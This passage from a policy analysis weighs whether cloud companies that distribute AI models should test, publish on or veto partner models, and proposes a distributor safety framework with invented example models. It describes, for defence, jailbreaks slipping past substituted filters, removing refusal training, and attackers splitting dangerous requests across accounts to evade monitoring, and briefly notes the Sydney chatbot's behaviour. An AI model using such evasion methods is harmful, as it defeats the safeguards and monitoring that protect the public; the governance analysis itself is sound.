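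m × t × (1 + d)

rounds. The 60 extra rounds are an upper limit, since few models are sold everywhere. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic described Claude as the only frontier model on all three major clouds.

Hyperscalers could afford the computing for threshold tests, but experts are harder to find, especially for biological and chemical weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is closely guarded. NIST warned that even developers may lack access to the specialists they need. Four companies would compete for the same few experts to answer roughly the same question.

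Repetition also increases the number of false alarms. If a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of failing any one company's test, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of four companies fails it is

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5 per cent

In practice the errors would overlap because testers often use similar question sets. The extra tests would then add fewer false alarms, but they would also reveal less.

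Testing in stages would cut costs considerably. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to expensive ones only when the results are unclear or worrying. If two of the ten models reached the expensive stage, the developers and the three cloud companies would need 16 expensive rounds a year between them instead of 80. A large catalogue would need a first screen in any case. Microsoft reported nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in May 2024, most of them presumably far too weak to need a full threshold test. Cost is therefore a good reason to limit repeat testing to a few important tests, but a poor reason to rule it out altogether.

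### Conflicts of interest

A hyperscaler that tests a partner's model may own part of the partner, earn money from selling the model and sell a competing one. US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff documented these ties in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They drew partly on internal documents to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships gave the cloud companies significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. All three companies also sold their own models on the same platforms that offered their partners' models.

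The sums have grown since then. Amazon's accounts list $18 billion invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) noted that Google is another major backer of Anthropic, despite building its own models. The Decoder reported that Amazon has also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival.

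Amazon could therefore gain from failing a Claude model, because some customers might switch to Nova. Even a slow test could cost Anthropic weeks of sales when a new model has its greatest advantage. Anthropic would have to take the threat seriously, since cloud marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

But Amazon also has strong reasons to approve the model. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS, according to Amazon. Blocking a new version would cost Amazon sales, reduce the value of its own investment and send customers to Google or Microsoft for the same model. With a partner of this size, Amazon seems more likely to leave its veto unused than to abuse it. The risk of abuse is greater for a small developer if the cloud company has no stake in it and sells a competing model.

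The FTC study found that at least one cloud company tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies', and used the figures in business decisions. This is evidence of the conflicting interests, but not of biased safety tests. The study is about competition, and the staff did not judge whether any company had broken the law.

Early access for testing would let cloud companies learn more about developers they compete with. FTC staff reported that the partnerships already give cloud companies some access to their partners' models and development methods, and that one company's internal document mentioned the risk of cloud partners "cloning" their partners' research. A hyperscaler would need to keep its testers separate from the teams that build and sell its own models.

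### Security

The copy of Heron without refusal training is the most dangerous one to lose, because a thief wouldn't need a jailbreak. If the developer sent it to three cloud companies before release, each company would also have to guard against theft through its own staff and systems. NIST advises developers to restrict access to weights even within their own organisations, partly because of the risk from insiders. BSA said that opening a model to third parties "may create new vulnerabilities".

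The added risk depends on the kind of access. A developer can keep the unprotected copy on its own systems and let outside testers send it prompts without giving them the weights. Cloud companies already have much of the sensitive material. They store the finished weights of the partner models they host, and Axios reported that Anthropic has agreed to buy computing capacity from Amazon to train Claude as well as run it. The new risk would come mainly from letting more people use an unprotected version.

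Developers already accept some of this risk for government testers. According to NIST, agreements with frontier developers give US officials privileged access to models before release, and the companies waive their terms of service so the officials can attempt jailbreaks. Security is a reason to limit how many outsiders have such access and to control it closely, but it doesn't rule out every outside test.

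### Testing without a veto

A distributor could test a model and send the results to its developer without claiming the power to block the model. The arguments for leaving threshold tests to developers apply differently to testing a model than to blocking it.

| Argument | Against any threshold testing by distributors | Against a distributor's veto |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Strong if the developer does not help; weaker if it supplies an unprotected copy and checks for memorised questions | Strong, because a badly informed test could block a safe model |
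| Control | Weak, because the developer can act on a result that the distributor reports | Weak, because a distributor can decline to sell a model without being able to retrain it |
| Single responsibility | Weak, unless the developer cuts back its own tests | Strong, because two companies would make release decisions |
| Cost | Strong against repeating every test | Moderate, because false alarms would delay sales |
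| Conflict of interest | Moderate, because testers could learn a competitor's secrets | Strong, because the distributor could profit from its own verdict |
| Security | Strong for unprotected or unreleased versions; weak for a product already on sale | None beyond the risk from the test itself |

If the developer cooperates fully, the only strong arguments against testing by the distributor are cost and security, and both depend on how much the distributor tests and at what stage. The case against giving the distributor a veto is stronger, because the conflict of interest and the need for one company to answer for the decision matter more for a veto than for a test.

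### Developers that do not test, or should not be the only testers

Leaving threshold tests to developers works only if developers run them. The developers of the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models on Bedrock are not among the twelve with published frameworks, so leaving the tests to them may mean that nobody commits to a threshold test. The argument that developers have better information is also weaker for these models, because a distributor can remove the refusal training from an open-weight model itself, although it still can't search the training data.

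Government testers could fill part of this gap. According to NIST, the US centre that is now CAISSI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But it finished after the release, when anyone could already download the weights, and it has no duty to test a model before a cloud company starts selling it.

Developers that have frameworks still have a strong interest in passing their own models, since they earn nothing from a model they hold back. Anthropic and Meta have already loosened their commitments to halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 50 per cent for third-party replication, because Anthropic promised to publish key materials but did not require outsiders to repeat its tests.

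Outsiders can't easily make up for this without the developer's consent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a growing literature arguing that test results are credible only if people independent of the developer can examine the model. Yet developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing that access.

People who give developers the leading role have also wanted outside checks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) assigned frontier developers a "special responsibility" because of their expertise and access to models, but also called for mandatory external audits. NIST recommended choosing red teams partly for their independence from the developer.

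The developer's interest in release is therefore a convincing reason for someone else to check the tests, but not for a hyperscaler to do it. A company with $18 billion invested in a developer is not an independent judge of that developer's models. Specialist evaluators and government testers have fewer financial conflicts, but they usually depend on the developer for access. A hyperscaler has more bargaining power, because it can refuse to sell a model until the developer provides the access or test results it wants.

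## The case for hyperscalers testing partner models themselves

A hyperscaler can use its bargaining power to get a developer's test results, but it could also run its own tests. These would be worthwhile even if the developer is better at testing, because a weaker tester can still catch a danger the developer missed, and the product the hyperscaler sells may differ from the one the developer tested. Hyperscalers also have more staff and computing power than most other outside testers.

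### How little developers promise in writing

Developers' published commitments are thin, which is one reason to want a second tester. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The standard was demanding, but a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

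Some individual scores matter more to a distributor than the totals. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A distributor reading such a policy can't predict what the developer will do when a model crosses a threshold, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the developer followed the policy.

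However, SaferAI scored developers' documents rather than their conduct, and a developer may test more or less thoroughly than it promises. SaferAI acknowledges this, and also that the scoring involved judgement and recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A score of 18 per cent therefore means that outsiders have little in writing to hold the developer to, which is a good reason to ask for evidence as well as promises. It does not measure how often the developer's tests miss a danger.

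That evidence does not have to come from a hyperscaler. None of the hyperscalers' frameworks scored higher than Anthropic's, so if a weak framework is a reason to doubt a developer's tests, it is also a reason to doubt a hyperscaler's.

### What a second test adds

Suppose a developer's threshold test misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, and a distributor's test, run with less information, misses one 40 per cent of the time. These rates are invented. If the errors are independent, a miss by the developer makes a miss by the distributor no more likely, and the chance that both miss the danger is

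0.20 × 0.40 = 8 per cent

The distributor's test misses 40 per cent of dangers and the developer's misses 20 per cent, but using both reduces the share missed to 8 per cent.

The gain shrinks if the two companies share methods. They might use the same sets of questions, hire the same specialists and overlook the same way of drawing out an answer. The combined rate is

0.20 × c

where c is the chance that the distributor misses a danger that the developer has already missed. With independent errors, c is 0.4. If the distributor misses everything that the developer missed, c is 1 and the combined rate stays at 20 per cent. Real tests probably fall somewhere in between, because some dangers are hard for anyone to find.

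A second test also adds false alarms. If the developer wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models and the distributor 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of them flags a safe model is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 per cent

if their errors are independent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. In the last column, the distributor repeats all of the developer's mistakes and adds some of its own.

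| | Developer alone | Both, with independent errors | Both, with fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that nobody catches, out of 100 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Safe models that at least one company flags, out of 900 | 45 | About 131 | 90 |

If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test catches 12 more dangerous models and wrongly flags about 86 more safe ones, or roughly seven false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught. The ratio gets worse if dangerous models are rarer. If the errors are fully shared, the second test catches no additional dangerous models and still doubles the number of false alarms. Whether seven false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a model is flagged. A week of further tests might be reasonable if it means catching a dangerous model, but keeping seven safe models off the market would be much harder to justify.

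A hyperscaler should write its own test questions instead of copying the developer's, and keep them secret. Its errors will then overlap less with the developer's, and the model can't have memorised the answers. This partly makes up for a distributor's inability to search the training data for test questions. The hyperscaler would still need the developer's help to get a copy without refusal training, but it could test that copy using its own methods.

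### Staff and computing power

Microsoft already tests some partner models. In a statement for the UK government's 2023 AI summit, Microsoft (2023) described its AI Red Team, set up in 2018, as independent of the groups that build its models and products. The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says the company's reviews and red-teaming in 2024 covered every flagship model added to Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says Microsoft has since formed a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities.

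Microsoft red-teamed OpenAI's models even though its framework probably doesn't require it to assess partner models. But red-teaming a product is different from testing whether a model reaches a capability threshold, and the number of red-teaming operations is weak evidence of how thorough they were.

When Amazon tested its own Nova models, it worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for deception by models, according to its answers published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute. A hyperscaler can therefore hire expertise it lacks, but if the developer hires the same specialists, the two companies' tests are more likely to share errors.

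### The same model behind different safeguards

A developer's red team normally tests a model with the developer's own filters and monitoring in place. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the earlier examples, relies on a filter that checks the model's answers, and a cloud company replaces that filter with its own. A jailbreak that the developer's filter stops may get past the cloud company's, so even if the developer's red team found no working jailbreaks, that would be weak evidence that the cloud company's product resists them.

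Bedrock's filters combine fixed rules with machine-learning classifiers, according to Amazon's summit statement, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Microsoft turned on its content filter by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted, so a jailbreak that worked on a downloaded copy might have failed on Microsoft's platform.

Monitoring is even harder for the developer to test. Amazon said it might give developers combined, anonymised figures from its classifiers, but not customers' prompts or the models' answers. An attacker could split a dangerous project into many harmless-looking requests, and on Bedrock only AWS could connect them. Anthropic can test how Claude responds to each request, but it would need AWS's cooperation to learn whether AWS notices the pattern.

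Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat, a search chatbot built partly on GPT-4, shows why the finished product needs its own test. Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed the model together. Microsoft's experts then ran many more rounds of red-teaming on the chatbot, which had its own instructions, filters and links to search results. Microsoft also limited the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations could drift. Testing GPT-4 alone would have missed some of these problems.

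The extra testing did not prevent an embarrassing launch. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* reports that Sydney became notorious after the journalist Kevin Roose wrote about his disturbing conversations with it. Either Microsoft's testers missed the behaviour or the company underestimated it.

The argument from differences in deployment mostly supports testing safeguards rather than repeating the developer's capability test. The exception is when a platform makes the model more capable, for example by connecting it to tools the developer did not test. The developer's score may then be too low, and the cloud company is the obvious one to measure the difference. Microsoft now takes a similar approach in its internal rules. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company has reorganised its Responsible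 AI Standard around models, platform services and applications.

Hyperscalers have less reason to test a partner's model themselves when the developer's safeguards come with it. Anthropic's classifiers still run when AWS sells Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, so Anthropic's tests are more informative about that product than they would be if AWS had replaced the classifiers.

### The Deployment Safety Board

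Microsoft and OpenAI tried joint review before any developer had published a threshold framework. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. If a model reached one, the board was to review it before its first release or before either company used it in a product.

Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks, drawing on adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The review also covered the model's capabilities. By October 2023, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of its own products, with their additional safeguards in place.

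In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India before the board had approved it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) raised the case in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Relying on reporting by *The New York Times*, they wrote that Microsoft at first denied the test and admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. In February 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models.

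OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, says Altman did not tell them about the test in India. He also told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

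In May 2026, former OpenAI staff testified about the company's safety reviews in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that the model used in India did not pose a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to set "strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

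Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati did not believe him. This was probably the same board, although Dupré does not name it.

There is little public sign that the joint board still decides on releases, though neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seems to have announced that it has closed. In August 2024, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI what threshold triggered a review and how the board reached its decisions. They also cited an OpenAI statement from that May about a different body, a Safety Advisory Group that reviewed capability reports and made recommendations before deployment. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* now describes a central internal oversight process, and the company's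 frontier framework leaves deployment decisions to its own executives.

### Joint review or separate tests

A joint board makes it easier to share information. OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-4, and Microsoft knew how the model would work inside Bing. The companies could agree on one set of thresholds and avoid running every test twice.

But a joint board is worse at catching mistakes. If its members all read the same documents about the same tests, they are likely to share the same blind spots, and c will be close to 1. Both companies also wanted to release GPT-4. In India, the distributor went ahead without the board's approval, which is some evidence against expecting a hyperscaler to be the more cautious partner. But this is only one case, and Campbell did not consider the model very dangerous.

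Joint boards would also be harder to run now that developers sell through several clouds. Anthropic would need a separate board with each of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or a single board where those three competitors could learn about one another's plans.

The Deployment Safety Board is therefore a useful precedent for sharing information but a poor one for checking a developer's tests. A better arrangement would have the developer and the hyperscaler agree on thresholds and access in advance, test separately, and compare results only when both had finished. Microsoft's separate product review is a closer precedent for the hyperscaler's test.

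### Advise, publish or veto

A hyperscaler that tests a partner's model itself could tell the developer the result privately, publish it, or refuse to sell the model if it fails. Few people seem to have asked hyperscalers in particular to do any of these things. Most public advocates of outside testing want governments or independent bodies to run the tests.

If the hyperscaler only advises, the developer still decides whether to release the model. Amazon and Microsoft have supported similar practices. Amazon said it passes abuse reports that affect a third-party product to that product's maker. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Microsoft was working on guidance for disclosing dangerous capabilities found in frontier models.

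BSA, the trade body that defended developers' in-house red teams, comes closest to criticizing this approach. When the advice is private, a false alarm does little harm beyond the time it takes to investigate. The main weakness of private advice is that the developer can ignore a real danger without anyone else finding out.

Publishing test results makes bad ones harder to ignore. Warren and Trahan quote Altman's 2023 written testimony to the Senate, which called for "internal and external testing prior to release and publication of evaluation results". He was describing safety requirements for AI companies in general, not a duty for cloud providers.

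BSA points out that companies apply the same red-teaming techniques differently, which is a good objection to publishing scores alone. If Heron's developer reported 75 per cent and a hyperscaler reported 50 per cent, readers couldn't tell whether the companies disagreed about the model or had run different tests. The hyperscaler would need to publish enough about its methods to explain the gap, while leaving out details that would help an attacker and giving the developer time to fix any jailbreak. If both companies published their results for many models, outsiders could start to see how much the companies' errors overlapped.

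Under the veto version, a hyperscaler would promise not to sell any model that failed its test. That would keep the model off only its own platform, whereas a joint board with the power to approve a model's first release could in principle have kept it off the market.

Several people have argued that someone outside the developer should be able to stop a release, but they had other bodies in mind:

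- Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI in October 2026 to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.
- Warren and Trahan asked whether OpenAI's planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute would let the institute delay or halt a release.
- Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, told the court in the Musk case that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal". She argued for stronger government regulation, TechCrunch reported.
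- Microsoft supported licensing for highly capable frontier models in 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, called for global rules with an emergency brake in October 2026, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*.

UC Today's *The New Standard* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have also backed government-led testing. No trade body or developer seems to have campaigned against giving hyperscalers a veto, perhaps because nobody prominent has proposed it. Conflicts of interest and false alarms are still strong objections to such a veto.

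Publishing test results is the best of the three options, provided the hyperscaler concentrates on a few high-risk models and tests them as its customers will use them. Amazon's June 2026 test of Claude Fable 5 shows that a hyperscaler can examine a partner's model itself. It could act on its findings without an automatic veto, because it can already decline to sell a model. If it published a failing result and kept selling the model, customers and regulators could ask why.

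## The case for a different framework for distributors, and what it would contain

Few distributors could run good threshold tests, and even a hyperscaler could test only a small part of its catalogue. People who take the third position would base a distributor's duties on what it controls and leave capability thresholds to developers. A distributor decides whether to list a model and who may use it. If it runs the model for customers, it can also filter prompts and answers and monitor for misuse.

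Under this framework, a distributor's main decision would be whether it has enough evidence to offer a model in a particular way, and what it must do while the model is available, rather than whether the model is too dangerous to release. Even a repository could make that decision, though it hosts far too many models to test and rarely knows how they were trained.

### Published proposals

In one short entry of its unfinished 2025 draft, NIST wrote that model hosting platforms can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and can help enforce those terms with systems that monitor for and report evidence of misuse. Under a second entry, app stores and similar platforms can also put safeguards around any model that people use directly on the platform. Under a third, companies that supply computing can protect the model weights and agree with developers on how much security the risk calls for.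 All three entries apply to a hyperscaler because it does all three jobs.

Developers also need distributors' help to follow some of NIST's advice. NIST recommends that developers ask their distribution channels, such as cloud companies' APIs and open repositories, to monitor for misuse and share what they find. It also recommends that developers publish how they apply safeguards in each channel, and consider rolling back or withdrawing a model that proves too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, could do little of this on Bedrock without AWS.

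The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the advice to companies other than developers and wanted more of it. It suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set norms for how developers document their handling of misuse risks. It also warned that vague documents often achieve nothing, and that monitoring should not give developers indiscriminate access to users' conversations. The group preferred techniques that reveal only anonymised, aggregated prompts. Those can show that people are misusing a model, but they don't identify the attackers a cloud company would need to suspend. NIST's suggestion of automated scans, followed by human checks of whatever they flag, is a reasonable compromise.

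*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) covers hosting services and others as well as developers. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and advocacy groups, first wrote it for developers in 2023 and expanded it after public comments. It reasoned that many separate companies build and deploy open models, so they should share the work of reducing the risks.

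The details come from a workshop that the nonprofit held with GitHub, the code-sharing platform owned by Microsoft, in April 2024. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, listed 15 measures and assigned each to the companies best placed to take it. Hosting services have a leading role in five of them:

- moderating the models they host
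- setting up channels for reporting incidents
- penalising users who break the rules
- deciding in advance when to stop hosting a model
- publishing transparency reports.

Srikumar and colleagues gave distributors a supporting role in monitoring, but none in safety and misuse evaluations. They assigned those evaluations to developers, with support from companies that adapt models or build them into products.

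Srikumar and colleagues also argued that how closely a service monitors a model should depend on how much control it has over the model's use. A hosting service that runs a model should monitor its use directly, much as the maker of an application would. If users download the model, the service can only respond to reports of abuse and make harmful versions harder to find. The third position relies on this principle, although Srikumar and colleagues applied it only to open models.

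Srikumar and colleagues suggested that hosting services could review the documentation for models that meet "specific criteria", which they did not define, before anyone can download the models. Reviewers would check that the documentation was complete and showed that the developer had tested the model properly. Srikumar and colleagues saw two drawbacks. Developers of open models revise them constantly, and a service that approves each upload may start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. Both are serious problems for a repository that anyone can upload to, but they matter much less to a hyperscaler, which already chooses the models in its catalogue.

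GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) calls the guidance an important step forward. A large distributor has therefore publicly supported duties of this kind, though endorsing voluntary advice from its own workshop committed GitHub to little.

Distributors have to work with incomplete safety documentation. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, a document that describes a model and its limits, but only 376 cards had any safety information, and only 106 models had an acceptable-use policy. The safety sections often included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but no explanation of what the developer had tested. Popular models were no better documented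 than others, so demand from users does not seem to be improving the cards.

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would record which other models influenced a model, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it responded to realistic attempts at misuse. The card is meant for open-weight models on repositories and on services such as Bedrock. They suggest that platforms verify the information and remove or restrict models with a record of misuse. The proposal excludes closed models, so a hyperscaler would have to get similar information about those from its partner by contract.

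### What happened at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai

Distributors have been making decisions about models for years, mostly without a framework. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, handled problematic models.

In 2022, the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher retrained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan message board. He used the model, GPT-4chan, to post there more than 30,000 times, then put it on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that made it easy to use. Staff later blocked access completely and wrote that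 they had found no licence or access control that would limit the model to research.

In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff cited a ban on political use in the licence of the software it was built on. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such a model as legitimate satire. When Chinese authorities asked GitHub to remove similar projects in 2021, it apparently refused to remove them worldwide. A platform that enforces any licence a developer writes can end up enforcing rules it would never have chosen, so Gorwa and Veale recommend that platforms recognise only licences from a pre-approved list.

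In 2021, GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to attack Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hackers were already using the flaws, but security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists. Some suspected that GitHub had acted to protect Microsoft, its owner. A hyperscaler would face the same kind of conflict of interest if it tested a competitor's model. After consulting users, GitHub settled on a narrower policy aimed at attacks that use its servers to deliver malware.

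Removing a model did not always keep it off a platform. GitHub took down copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale still found copies there in 2023. Civitai had rules against sexual images of real people by then, but its human moderators checked a model's new images only if somebody had marked the model as depicting a real person or a minor. People planning abuse had a clear incentive not to mark their models this way.

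*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. That broke Hugging Face's rules too, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

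These cases mostly concern hate speech, satire and sexual images. They are good evidence of how platforms make decisions under pressure, but weaker evidence of how they would handle a model over a capability threshold. A moderator can see what an image model produces, but can't tell from a few answers whether a language model would help someone build a weapon.

Gorwa and Veale recommend "evidence packs", standard forms listing the proof a platform needs before it will act on a report about a model. They also recommend that platforms employ red teams to look for harmful models, draw on outside experts, and support an appeals system. They do not think platforms should try to check every model for every harm. They think European law gives little guidance because the AI Act treats these platforms as neither developers nor users of AI. Calling them distributors under the Act would conflict with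 the rules that limit a platform's liability for what its users upload.

### The parts of a distributor's framework

None of these proposals links a distributor's duties to a developer's capability thresholds. A framework that did so could combine seven parts, most of which have a published source or are already in use.

**The trigger** for close attention depends on the developer's rating and on how the distributor offers the model. A model would count as over a threshold if it had reached any level at which its developer's framework requires extra safeguards. The distributor could then use each developer's rating without inventing a common scale. But a developer could avoid scrutiny by publishing no framework, so the distributor would also run a quick test of general ability on unrated models. It would treat the strong ones as over a threshold until it had evidence that they were not.

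| Developer's rating | The distributor runs the model | The distributor offers the files for download |
|---|---|---|
| Below every threshold, with results to support it | Short file of evidence, routine monitoring | Short file of evidence, routine moderation |
| Over a threshold | Full file, safeguards that match the developer's service, approval by a senior manager | Full file, including tests of a copy without refusal training, and approval by a senior manager |
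| No rating | Cheap screen, then the steps for "over a threshold" if the model is strong | The same screen and steps |

Downloads need tests without refusal training because the user can remove it.

**The file of evidence** is what the distributor must have before it lists a model. For a model over a threshold, the file would contain:

- the exact version that the developer tested, with a checksum (a short code calculated from the files) to confirm that it is the version on offer
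- threshold test results with and without refusal training, the elicitation methods, and the check for memorised answers
- the safeguards on the developer's own service, how red teams attacked them, and any jailbreaks that still work
- the other models and AI-generated data that influenced this one
- the licence, and a person at the developer who handles urgent reports.

A developer could show its most sensitive results to a few of the distributor's testers in confidence.

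**Tests** would cover whatever the file left uncertain. If the distributor replaced the developer's filters, it would red-team the replacements. If it connected the model to new tools, it would measure whether those tools made the model more dangerous. It would run a capability test only if the developer had no credible result. Microsoft's red-teaming of the models it sold for OpenAI is the closest existing practice.

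**Safeguards** would have to be at least as good as those on the developer's own service. One way to check is to send the same attack prompts to both services. If A is the share that gets past the developer's safeguards and D the share that gets past the distributor's, the rule is

D ≤ A

This catches only known kinds of attack, so the distributor would also need a red team to look for new ones. The distributor's monitoring would have to match the developer's, because an attacker who can try thousands of prompts unnoticed may eventually find one that works. Anthropic made a similar commitment as a developer in its earlier promise about safeguards on partners' platforms.

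**Monitoring and reporting** would follow NIST's advice. The distributor would look for misuse wherever it runs the model, tell the developer about new jailbreaks, and give customers and outsiders a way to report problems. NIST also recommends defining in advance which incidents to report and using a standard format. That would help a developer whose model is on several clouds notice the same attack on each.

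**Rules for suspension**, written before the model goes on sale, would set deadlines for fixing safety problems. For example, if a serious jailbreak still worked after seven days, the distributor would limit the model to vetted customers, and after 14 days it would suspend the model. Fixing the deadlines in advance makes it harder to put off suspending a model that is earning money. Developers and users would also need a way to appeal, since platforms sometimes remove legitimate work.

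A named decision-maker outside the sales team would have to approve each model over a threshold. The distributor would publish the framework, a summary of each decision, and the number of models it had refused, restricted or suspended.

| Part | Published source | Already in use | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Chae and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for more capable models | Microsoft screens models it trains or substantially fine-tunes | Combining the developer's rating with the way the model is offered |
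| File of evidence | Srikumar and colleagues; Chae and colleagues | Model cards on Hugging Face | Requiring threshold results before listing |
| Tests | NIST advises testing models again inside products | Microsoft's red-teaming of OpenAI's models | Choosing tests according to gaps in the file |
| Safeguards | NIST | Anthropic's classifiers on Bedrock | Using the developer's service as the minimum |
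| Monitoring and reporting | NIST; Srikumar and colleagues | AWS's abuse detection | Very little |
| Rules for suspension | Srikumar and colleagues | AWS can suspend customers; Hugging Face and GitHub remove models | Deadlines agreed before listing |
| Decision-maker and publication | Srikumar and colleagues, on transparency reports | Microsoft's executives approve its own models; GitHub publishes government takedown requests | A named person responsible for models the company did not train |

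### A closed model over a threshold

Three invented models show how the parts would work together. The first is Heron, the closed model from the earlier examples. Its developer rates it as over the threshold for biological weapons, and a cloud company wants to sell it.

The developer sends the cloud company a full file that includes Heron's scores with and without refusal training, the check for memorised answers, and the red team's final report. The cloud company has no reason to repeat the biology test. Heron is already in the highest category, so another high score would change nothing, and the company would be unlikely to relax its safeguards because of a low score from its own less-informed testers.

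The file has one important gap, because the red team attacked the developer's service and the cloud company plans to use its own filters. The cloud company's testers send the same 500 attack prompts to both services. Ten get through on the developer's and 30 on the cloud company's, so A is 2 per cent, D is 6 per cent, and Heron can't go on sale yet. The company adds the developer's filter to its own, and the number of prompts that get through falls to eight. Its red team finds no new way past the filters, and the named manager approves the listing.

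Six weeks later, the cloud company's monitoring system links requests from three accounts that look harmless individually but together amount to a request for help with a dangerous experiment. The company suspends the accounts and describes the method to the developer, without passing on other customers' prompts. The developer finds that the method also works on its own service and fixes its filter in four days, within the deadline. The cloud company has improved the safety of both services without running a threshold test.

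### An open-weight model with no framework

The second model, Osprey, is open-weight, and its developer has no framework. Its model card lists scores for coding and mathematics and includes a warning that it may produce harmful content. The cloud company's screen shows that Osprey is almost as capable overall as Heron, so the company asks the developer for threshold results, but the developer has none.

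The company now has to test Osprey's capabilities itself. The licence allows it to fine-tune the model, so its testers remove the refusal training from their own copy. They also write new biology questions, which Osprey can't have memorised. Osprey answers 66 per cent correctly. For comparison, the company asks Heron's developer to run the same questions on Heron without refusal training, and Heron scores 70 per cent. The company decides that Osprey is close enough to count as over the threshold.

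For Osprey, the distributor's framework has effectively become a threshold framework that uses another developer's threshold. A government or specialist assessment could replace the company's own test, but only if it came before the company had to decide.

The rule on safeguards also needs adjusting, because Osprey's developer may have none worth matching. The company therefore uses Heron's safeguards as the minimum. It adds the biology filters, monitors prompts and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model.

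An attacker could still download Osprey and run it elsewhere. The safeguards protect against people who lack the hardware or skill to do that, and Srikumar and colleagues note that nobody knows how many users prefer cloud services for those reasons. The number could be substantial because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but it would not include a determined group with money.

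### An altered copy on a repository

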